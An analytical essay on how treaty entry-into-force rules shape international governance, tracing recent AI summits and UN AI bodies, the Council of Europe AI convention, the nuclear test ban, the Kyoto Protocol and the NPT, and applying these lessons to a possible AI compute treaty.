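The United States may have gained a better text in New Delhi by refusing to sign in Paris, but this is uncertain. The Paris signatories had backed the UN's planned bodies on AI. The New Delhi text leaves those bodies out and includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty". The United States had used similar wording at the UN in 2025, when it said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". These changes are consistent with a concession to Washington, but India had its own reasons to avoid outside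 control and to concentrate on development. The day before the declaration appeared, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning against "bureaucracies and centralized control". The declaration created neither, so he could endorse it without contradicting himself.

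### The General Assembly goes ahead

Kratsios had taken the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration holds this position because it wants American technology and standards to become the global benchmark and because it doubts the large-scale risks that would justify international rules. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

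Other governments in the debate wanted more than the UN had offered. According to the United Nations' transcript, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone argued that the world needed global governance because a few countries and companies hold so much of the power. The American veto in the Council ruled out binding action there.

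In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on what research shows about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Consensus was easier to reach because the resolution covers only non-military AI and the panel's reports must not prescribe policy.

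The United States did oppose the next step, the appointment of the panel's members, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments and left the panel with a mandate but no members. Because the Assembly decided by vote, the panel could begin work, with two American scientists among its members.

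The Assembly held an opening meeting of the Dialogue the day after the Security Council debate (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Assembly's resolution scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its first report, and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue and the panel are useful, particularly to governments with few AI experts of their own, but neither can adopt rules, so by late 2026 the Assembly's votes had imposed no limit on any developer. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more generally that states still make the decisive choices in international AI talks, even where companies and campaigners take part, and that their agreements are soft law.

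The G20, a group of major economies, also adopted a declaration with passages on AI without the United States, which stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join the declaration. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that such norms are "sticky" and that a country that joins late may have to accept them. That could be true of technical standards that companies must meet to sell abroad, but it is less plausible for non-binding language about development, which American companies can ignore without losing customers.

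### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest legally by producing a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have consented to be bound. No particular country's consent is required, so no single refusal can block it.

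States outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped draft its AI convention but had no vote on the final text, which the Council's members adopted. The United States still got much of what it wanted. It had pressed for a treaty that would apply mainly to governments. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems.

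These are large gaps for frontier AI, because private companies build most of the leading models and a dangerous system could cause harm before its release. The remaining obligations still bind any state that ratifies. For example, each party has to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the treaty, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. No signatory ratified it in the first year. The United States had signed under Joe Biden, four months before Donald Trump returned to office, and might never be bound by the treaty. It had no power to block the treaty, but the drafters had weakened the text because they wanted American participation, which a low threshold for entry into force does nothing to secure.

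### Does the voting rule matter if the leaders don't want limits?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would say that this history has little to do with consent rules. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that no major AI power wants an agreement that the others could accept. He thinks researchers mistake this for a coordination problem that a well-designed agreement could solve to everyone's satisfaction.

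Leicht argues that the United States needs little from others because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. Both it and China would have reason to resist verification, since inspectors might need access to confidential models and training methods. Middle powers lack the leverage to push either of them. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, and governments' views of AI may change several times in that period. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer-market regulation and nearly failed once heads of government started to see AI as a matter of economic strategy.

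In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the deadlock to a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players that better-designed summits cannot resolve. They make the same points as Leicht about American self-sufficiency and Chinese resistance to inspection, so their agreement adds little evidence. They add that private investment in AI far exceeds what states can spend, and that many developing countries prioritise access to the technology over rules for it.

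The episodes in this section mostly support the objection. No summit needed American consent, yet none produced a limit. The General Assembly outvoted the United States by 115 votes but could not bind it. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contained no limits, so American endorsement of them doesn't show that the United States was once willing to accept any.

The objection is weaker as a claim about the future. American policy on signing declarations reversed between Seoul and Paris and again before New Delhi, and Washington has since agreed to hold talks on AI with China. Willingness to accept limits could change too, and the consent rule would then matter a great deal. If a leading state has a 10% chance of accepting a limit and forty other states each have an independent 95% chance, a treaty that needs all 41 has about a 1% chance of starting, and one that needs the leading state and any thirty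 of the others has a 10% chance. If the leading state's chance rises to 80%, the first treaty's chance rises to only about 10%, and the second's to 80%.

Leicht and Chatham House both consider a crisis the most likely cause of such a rise. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to shorten decision-making and "weaken vetoes", and cite the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. That case also shows the value of an easy consent rule. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. It needed only three states' consent to enter into force, which it did in October, and the Soviet Union ratified it in December. If the convention had required every nuclear power to ratify first, political attention might have faded before it took effect.

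Chernobyl is a favourable example, though, because reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technology. A crisis can also divide states. Chatham House cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and an AI disaster in one country might lead its rivals to speed up their own AI development.

Leicht wants narrow, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in part at an emergency summit, and expects institutions built in advance to suit the wrong problem. Wilkinson and colleagues instead want draft treaties with agreed red lines, AI safety institutes with formal powers in a crisis, and diplomatic back-channels. Either kind of draft would need a clause on entry into force, which negotiators could settle before any government knows which crisis will come or whether it will be the one refusing.

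## Named states and quotas: the nuclear test ban and the Kyoto Protocol

The clause on entry into force determines how many states, from none to dozens, can each hold up a finished treaty. Seven treaties show the main options.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 40 ratifications | 1997 | 1999 |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 60 ratifications | 1998 | 2002 |
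| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1998 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2016 | 2016 |
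| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | 1996 | Not in force |

When a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, its supporters can replace any ratification they fail to get with another. The United States stayed out of both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Rome Statute without delaying either. Large states are harder to replace when the ratifying states must also account for a set share of the problem, such as emissions, because it can take dozens of small emitters to make up for one big one. No state can be replaced if the treaty requires its ratification by name. The three states named in the Non-Proliferation Treaty all wanted that treaty, but several of the 44 named in the test ban did not want the ban.

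### Why the test ban needs 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids its parties from carrying out any nuclear explosion. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in the treaty have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026).

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints the annex that defines the list. Each of the 44 states was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The forum had admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, the day before the cut-off date. The list therefore covered every state that had nuclear weapons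 or seemed close to having them, without singling any out. It also gave a veto to Bangladesh, Peru, Vietnam and Zaire, which had only research reactors.

Britain, China and Russia were the main advocates of a strict condition, because they didn't want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. Johnson (2003) recounts in *Beyond Article XIV* that negotiators had earlier considered a "waiver conference", at which enough supporters could have brought the treaty into force without some of the listed states. They dropped the idea when several delegations objected. By the time many negotiators realised that the list would let opponents wreck the treaty, it was too late to restore the waiver. Canada, Austria and other middle powers obtained only a conference of ratifying states that may discuss how to speed up ratification. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament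 research group, even that conference must agree on measures by consensus.

India objected to the treaty itself before it objected to the list. In January 1996 its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, proposed that the preamble commit states to eliminating all nuclear weapons within an agreed period. The Acronym Institute records that India also wanted the treaty's principal aim to be an end to the "qualitative improvement" of these weapons. India's argument was serious, because the five recognised nuclear powers had the data from some 2,000 explosions and could go on refining their designs with computers and laboratory experiments. A ban on explosions alone would therefore restrict them less than it restricted India. But India also knew that the five would refuse a deadline for disarmament, and demanding one kept its own option to test open.

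India then called the entry-into-force clause coercive. Being on the list created no legal duty for India, but it meant the rest of the world would blame India for the delay and press it to join. Johnson thinks the clause increased India's hostility to the treaty and made refusal easier for its pro-nuclear politicians.

In August 1996 India used the consensus rule to stop the Conference on Disarmament from adopting or even forwarding the text. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. The Assembly could override India's objection to adoption, but the text still included the list, so India kept its veto over entry into force.

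### Nine missing states

By September 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states that still keep it out of force:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed
- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023

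Most of the ratifications have not brought the treaty closer to entry into force. When Johnson wrote in 2003, 105 states had ratified, including 32 of the 44. The total has since risen by 74, but the number among the 44 has risen only to 35. Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (formerly Zaire), Indonesia and Vietnam ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification.

The remaining holdouts also give one another reasons to refuse. In 2003 Pakistan tied its policy to India's, and many observers assumed China was waiting for the United States. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Senate could still approve it. Until it does, China can say it is only waiting for its main rival.

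Russia gave a similar reason for revoking its ratification. In October 2023 the speaker of its lower house complained that the United States had not ratified in 23 years, and the house voted unanimously to revoke. RMF24's *Nuklearna presja Moskwy. Rosja wraca do niepokojącej retoryki* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova repeated the argument on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, saying that Russia had kept its status for more than 20 years without any American progress and that this could not go on for ever. When one refusal is enough to block a measure, each further refusal has almost no downside for the state that makes it. Eight other states were already holding up the treaty, so Russia's revocation delayed nothing, and it gave Moscow the same legal freedom as Washington.

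The ratifying states have few ways to put pressure on the others, and Johnson describes how they gave one up. At their 2003 conference, Israel, which had not ratified the test ban, kept the final declaration from naming the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has never joined. South Africa, which had ratified the test ban, wanted the reference. Johnson argues that only states that had ratified should have been able to block consensus. That seems right, though a say in the wording of a conference declaration is a small incentive for a state deciding about nuclear weapons.

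### What works without entry into force

A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the treaty's monitoring network anyway. Its stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in autumn 2026 that more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities were ready. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. That is half the yield it was designed to detect and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Russia still operates its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. The last one began operating in December 2023, a month after Russia revoked its ratification.

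The moratoriums have mostly held too. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past thirty years, and none since North Korea's in 2017. The treaty explains only part of this restraint, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before its negotiations began. But France and China's last known tests were in 1996, as the talks were ending. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoriums of their own. Signing also has some legal force, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Floyd counts 188 signatories as having made that commitment.

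The main thing missing is on-site inspections, which become available only when the treaty enters into force. The monitoring network will never detect explosions close to zero yield. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors might have settled the matter. The accusation remains unresolved, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

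Kimball expects that an American test would lead other countries to test, and Russia has said it would respond in kind. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) quotes Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov as saying that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests altogether. Funding is another weakness. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that some countries are behind on their payments and that the EU is worried about a budget that doesn't keep up with inflation.

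Governments could agree on substitutes for some of the missing inspections. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary checks at their former test sites, an idea that some states dismissed as premature in 2005. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. If these included test sites, they could address accusations like the one about Lop Nur without the treaty entering into force. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no commitment on testing.

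### How the Kyoto Protocol came to depend on Russia

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries only. It did not require ratification by any named state, but the industrialised countries that ratified it had to account for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A single country could have blocked the protocol only if it had more than 45% of those emissions, and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1%.

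In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, partly because it set no limits for China or India. The remaining countries had 63.9% between them, only 8.9 points more than they needed, so any party with a larger share had become indispensable.

| Party | Share of 1990 emissions | Most the rest could reach without it or the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | 39.7% |
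| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.4% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 60.6% |
| Australia | 2.1% | 61.8% |

Japan alone fell just short of a veto, but Japan and Australia together could have blocked the protocol. Australia refused to ratify in June 2002, which reduced the margin to 6.8 percentage points and would have made Japan indispensable if Japan had not just ratified. The EU's share of emissions was larger than Russia's but gave it little bargaining power, because everyone knew that the EU wanted the protocol, while Russia could credibly threaten to refuse.

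By 2004 more than 120 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, well above the 55 required, but the industrialised ones among them accounted for only 44.2% of the emissions. Only Russian or American ratification could close the gap.

Russia had obtained its first concession by then. At Marrakesh in November 2001, the parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Its emission target was also very easy to meet, because it only had to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had since fallen by more than a third with the collapse of Soviet industry. It could sell the unused allowances to other countries.

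Russia had an obvious motive to join because it could sell allowances, but its hesitation may have been sincere. The United States would probably have been the largest buyer, so its refusal reduced what Russia could expect to earn. Andrei Illarionov, Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, also argued that the protocol would hold back Russian growth.

The EU could also offer to support Russia's bid to join the WTO, which needed the agreement of the existing members. On 21 May 2004 the EU agreed terms with Russia. It accepted a gradual rise in gas prices for Russian industry and dropped its demand that domestic prices match export prices. The same day, Putin said that the EU's flexibility on trade could only help Russia's attitude to Kyoto and that he would speed up ratification. His cabinet approved the protocol in September, parliament followed in October, and Kyoto entered into force on 16 February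 2005.

Historians and political scientists generally treat the two decisions as linked, and Putin's own words are the best evidence of a link. They are weaker evidence that the EU secured the ratification through the trade deal. No published agreement made one decision a condition of the other, and the EU had commercial reasons to settle the gas dispute anyway. Russia also expected money from selling emissions allowances and some credit for rescuing a treaty that Washington had abandoned. The trade deal probably influenced when Russia ratified and may have determined whether it did, but nobody has shown that Russia would have refused without it.

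The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia, but Russia needed the consent of other WTO members to join that organization. The EU could not deliver membership by itself, because other members had their own demands. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, held out until November 2011, and Russia joined only in August 2012.

### Why states ask for demanding thresholds

A government that ratifies an emissions limit before its competitors do may lose factories to them, and one that gives up nuclear tests may fall behind a rival that keeps improving its warheads. A threshold removes this risk by making each state's promise conditional on the others'. A high threshold can therefore attract ratifications that a lower one would not, because a cautious state can ratify early without being bound before the others. India and Pakistan did test in 1998, so the fear behind the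 list of 44 states was reasonable.

But the test ban already allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and a rival's nuclear test would presumably qualify. Britain, China and Russia could have accepted a lower threshold for entry into force and left if India tested. Leaving a treaty is embarrassing and slow, so this option protects a country less than a strict threshold does, but the difference hardly seems worth a treaty that has stayed out of force for thirty years.

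A low threshold can also put pressure on states that refuse to join. The same Geneva forum negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications from any states. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, so the convention was set to enter into force on 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved it five days before that date. If the Senate had waited, the United States would have had no seat on the new organisation's governing council, and American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The comparison makes simple counts of ratifications look somewhat better than they are, because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and was being asked to give up less.

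Negotiators of a cap on AI training might base the treaty's threshold for entry into force on computing power, as Kyoto's was based on emissions. If the treaty needed countries with 55% of the world's computing power for AI, any country with more than 45% would have a veto. If one large country refused, a middling country's ratification could also become essential, as Russia's did under Kyoto. Kyoto still counted Russia's emissions at their 1990 level fourteen years later. A fixed base year would go out of date sooner for data centres than it did for power stations, because shares of computing power would change quickly.

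### Provisional application and waivers

States can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The obligations then take effect, in whole or in part, for the states that accept them. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, provisionally for 47 years.

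Johnson proposed the same for the test ban. She argued that states had in effect begun provisional application when they set up the preparatory commission, and that a more formal step would make testing more politically damaging. Her best precedent is the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The break-up of the Warsaw Pact had complicated its ratification, so in July 1992 the parties agreed to apply parts of it provisionally, and by November it was fully in force. But those parties all wanted the treaty and needed time. Her other example, the seabed rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, is weaker. Industrialised countries had objected to those rules, and the 1994 agreement that states applied provisionally rewrote them largely to meet their objections.

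Provisional application cannot bind a state that rejects it, so it would not have brought inspectors to Lop Nur without China's consent. Governments also have reason to be careful with it. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that provisional application had still bound Russia, and ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

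A waiver can keep a strict threshold from blocking a treaty. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, set conditions as strict as the test ban's. Every state in the region had to ratify, and the nuclear powers had to accept separate protocols. However, any state could waive these conditions for itself. Eleven had done so by April 1969, and the treaty took effect among them. Brazil ratified in 1968 but kept the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it until it waived them in 1994. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002.

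The Tlatelolco clause let cautious states wait for their rivals without delaying everyone else. In an AI treaty, a similar clause would let willing states set up an inspectorate and start reporting incidents to each other while the United States and China each waited for the other to ratify. Neither country could stop the others from starting, but the largest training runs would stay outside the cap until both had joined.

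## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that stayed outside

All but five members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) renounce nuclear weapons altogether, which is more than the test ban would require of them. Yet the NPT entered into force in March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature. No single state could have held it up except its three depositary governments, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Nearly every state has since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea joined and then left.

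### The bargain, article by article

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main obligations, from the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, are these:

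| Article | Whom it binds | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer no nuclear weapons to anyone, and help no non-nuclear-weapon state to make them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Neither make nor acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all peaceful nuclear activities |
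| III | All parties | Export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards |
| IV | All parties | Share peaceful nuclear technology, which every party has a right to use |
| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | Any party that withdraws | Give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests |

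Nobody can check compliance with article VI the way inspectors check whether a country has diverted plutonium, because the article requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no date or number of warheads. Argentina complained that the treaty amounted to "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

States without nuclear weapons influenced the treaty's text. *The Nuclear Club* describes how the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles compared the draft unfavourably with Latin America's own nuclear treaty and pressed for changes. According to the dissertation *Into the bargain*, the treaty needed both agreement between the superpowers and broad international support to be legitimate. Mexico could not veto the NPT's entry into force, but its support was worth a concession, as American support was to the drafters of the Council of Europe's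 AI convention.

The treaty's 1968 terms are almost impossible to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board, so any one of more than thirty states can block it. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state without an amendment, because it first tested in 1974, after the treaty's cutoff for that status.

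### How the superpowers won over reluctant states

Offering every state the same treaty terms is an inefficient way to win over a few reluctant ones. Suppose nine states would join for a benefit worth 1 and a tenth only for a benefit worth 10. Uniform terms would have to give each state 10, or 100 in total. The sponsors could instead offer a treaty worth 1 to each state and a private deal worth another 9 to the tenth, which would total 19 and require one extra negotiation. If the tenth state's membership isn't worth the private deal to the sponsors, they do better to leave it out and penalise it.

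Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, builds this reasoning into a formal model. Let *z* be the intensity of a state's rivalry with a neighbour, *c* the cost of building nuclear weapons, *a* the reward for joining and *d* the penalty for staying out. The state is willing to join and comply, rather than stay out, if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

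It must also prefer compliance to secret cheating. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes detection and *s* the penalty for getting caught, that requires

*a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*.

Raising *q* from zero to a half doubles the first term on the right, so it takes more to keep reluctant members compliant when inspections are poor.

The model assumes that everyone knows what each state would accept in return for joining. Real negotiators don't, and states may exaggerate their reluctance, though having no veto over the NPT limited what most of them could demand.

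Several deals fit the model. NATO members already had American protection, and most joined the treaty readily. When South Korea planned to buy a plutonium separation plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country, and the purchase fell through. American diplomats also reassured Egypt that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its territory, joined in 1994 in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances about its borders from Britain, Russia and the United States. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and any government offered a similar assurance will probably remember that.

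Verdier also tested the model on the dates when states ratified. In his main estimate, covering 157 countries, a state in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41% lower than a similar state without one. A superpower's defence guarantee was associated with a 71% higher rate, while American aid made little difference. In Latin America, however, members of a defence pact with the United States were slower to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation. The guarantees were also not assigned at random, and NATO's predates the treaty by two decades, so the correlation doesn't establish that they persuaded any state to sign.

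Signing the treaty does not guarantee compliance either. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, distinguishes formal from effective commitment, remarking that "Iraq is no Costa Rica". Iraq ran a secret weapons programme employing about 7,000 people while it was a member of the NPT.

In a 2015 article reviewed in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Cold War superpowers colluded to enforce the treaty so that they could share the burden and keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. Coercing every state would have taken too many resources, so the arrangement worked only because most states complied willingly. The historian Leopoldo Nuti replies in the same forum that they neglect the wider Cold War, especially Soviet fears about West Germany and the effect of the Soviet Union reaching strategic parity. He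 adds that when non-proliferation conflicted with either superpower's overall strategy, that superpower put its strategy first.

Bell (2023) expects the United States to strike fewer such bargains in future and to "pay more" for those it gets. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warns that bilateral talks with Iran could undermine the treaty if Washington puts them ahead of talks among all members. This qualifies Verdier's account, in which side deals bring states into a common treaty.

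### What staying out cost

France and China lost the least by staying out. Both had tested before 1967, so they could join at any time and keep their weapons. Until then, the treaty's export rules did not bind them. France agreed in the 1970s to sell plutonium-separation plants to Pakistan and South Korea, though it completed neither sale, and China reportedly gave Pakistan extensive help with its bomb. Both joined in 1992 and faced no penalty for the 22 years they had spent outside.

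Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Staying out of the treaty has made it hard for Israel to buy power reactors abroad and has brought decades of criticism, but Israel has kept both its presumed arsenal and American support. After failing to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons, the United States pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested, according to a study discussed in Maddux's forum. South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Israel's absence has also made it harder for the treaty's members to agree. At their 2015 conference, the United States protected Israel, which had no vote, by blocking the final text over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

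For Pakistan, the penalty depended on how much Washington needed its help. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, said of the objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington stopped aid again in 1990 and imposed more sanctions after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted many of them after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistan lost a good deal of money and weaponry, but it built a bomb to match India's and bought civilian reactors from China.

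North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and later obtained a side payment by threatening to leave. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear declarations, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Under a deal the following year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It has since faced some of the heaviest sanctions the UN has imposed on any country, but it still has nuclear weapons. Article X requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council but gives the Council no power to refuse the withdrawal, and the parties have never agreed on whether North Korea's was valid.

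### India and the suppliers' club

India rejected the treaty as discriminatory. In 1974 it exploded a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports and decides by consensus. The group was weak at first. Verdier describes how France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium competed to build fuel plants abroad while the group went thirteen years without meeting. He finds that between 1977 and 1991 states joined the treaty at about half the rate of other periods. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* similarly argues that more countries can obtain what a weapons programme needs when suppliers compete.

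In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply non-nuclear-weapon states, including those outside the treaty, only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India would not accept inspectors in its weapons plants, so it lost access to most foreign fuel and reactors. By 2008 a shortage of uranium had left its power reactors running far below capacity.

The United States wanted a closer partnership with India and offered to help it gain access to civilian nuclear trade. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian and military plants and open the civilian ones to inspectors. India listed 14 of its 22 reactors, built or under construction, as civilian. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement on 1 August 2008. India still needed an exemption from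 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule, and any of the group's 45 members could block that exemption.

The first meeting, that August, failed after members proposed dozens of amendments. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted an automatic end to trade if India tested again, a ban on selling it enrichment and plutonium-separation technology, and regular reviews. The group met again in early September. Bush and his Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned other governments, and India's foreign minister publicly restated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out almost to the end, and China raised late doubts. On 6 September the group granted the exemption.

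The objecting states obtained India's statement and a clause allowing any member to call for consultations, but no automatic cut-off. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted stricter rules on selling enrichment technology, with NPT membership among the conditions. New Zealand had the same formal power to refuse as the United States, but a small country that used it alone would have had to answer to both Washington and New Delhi. Holding out therefore became harder for the remaining objectors each time another gave way.

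The exemption let India import uranium while keeping its weapons and eight uninspected reactors. Critics argued that foreign fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. The exemption also weakened the penalty for staying outside the treaty, which could have tempted members to leave, but none has since left to seek the same terms. The clearest reaction came from Pakistan. Since 2009, it has used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament to block talks on ending production of bomb material, citing the exemption among its reasons. Pakistan also had less of this material than India, so it might have blocked the talks even without the exemption.

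India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members must belong to the NPT, and several other governments had doubts. The group did not admit India then or at later meetings. China's refusal seems to have been decisive, because between 2016 and 2018 India joined three other export-control groups that also work by consensus but do not include China. Pakistan also had reason to hope India would be refused, because India, once a member, could have blocked Pakistan's application indefinitely.

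### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than observers expected in the 1960s. It's hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused, because states chose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb could sign without giving up anything it wanted, and its later restraint would look like a success for the treaty.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying the treaty in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls their result the most credible statistical answer so far. Of the 13 earlier studies Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed, six linked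 the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

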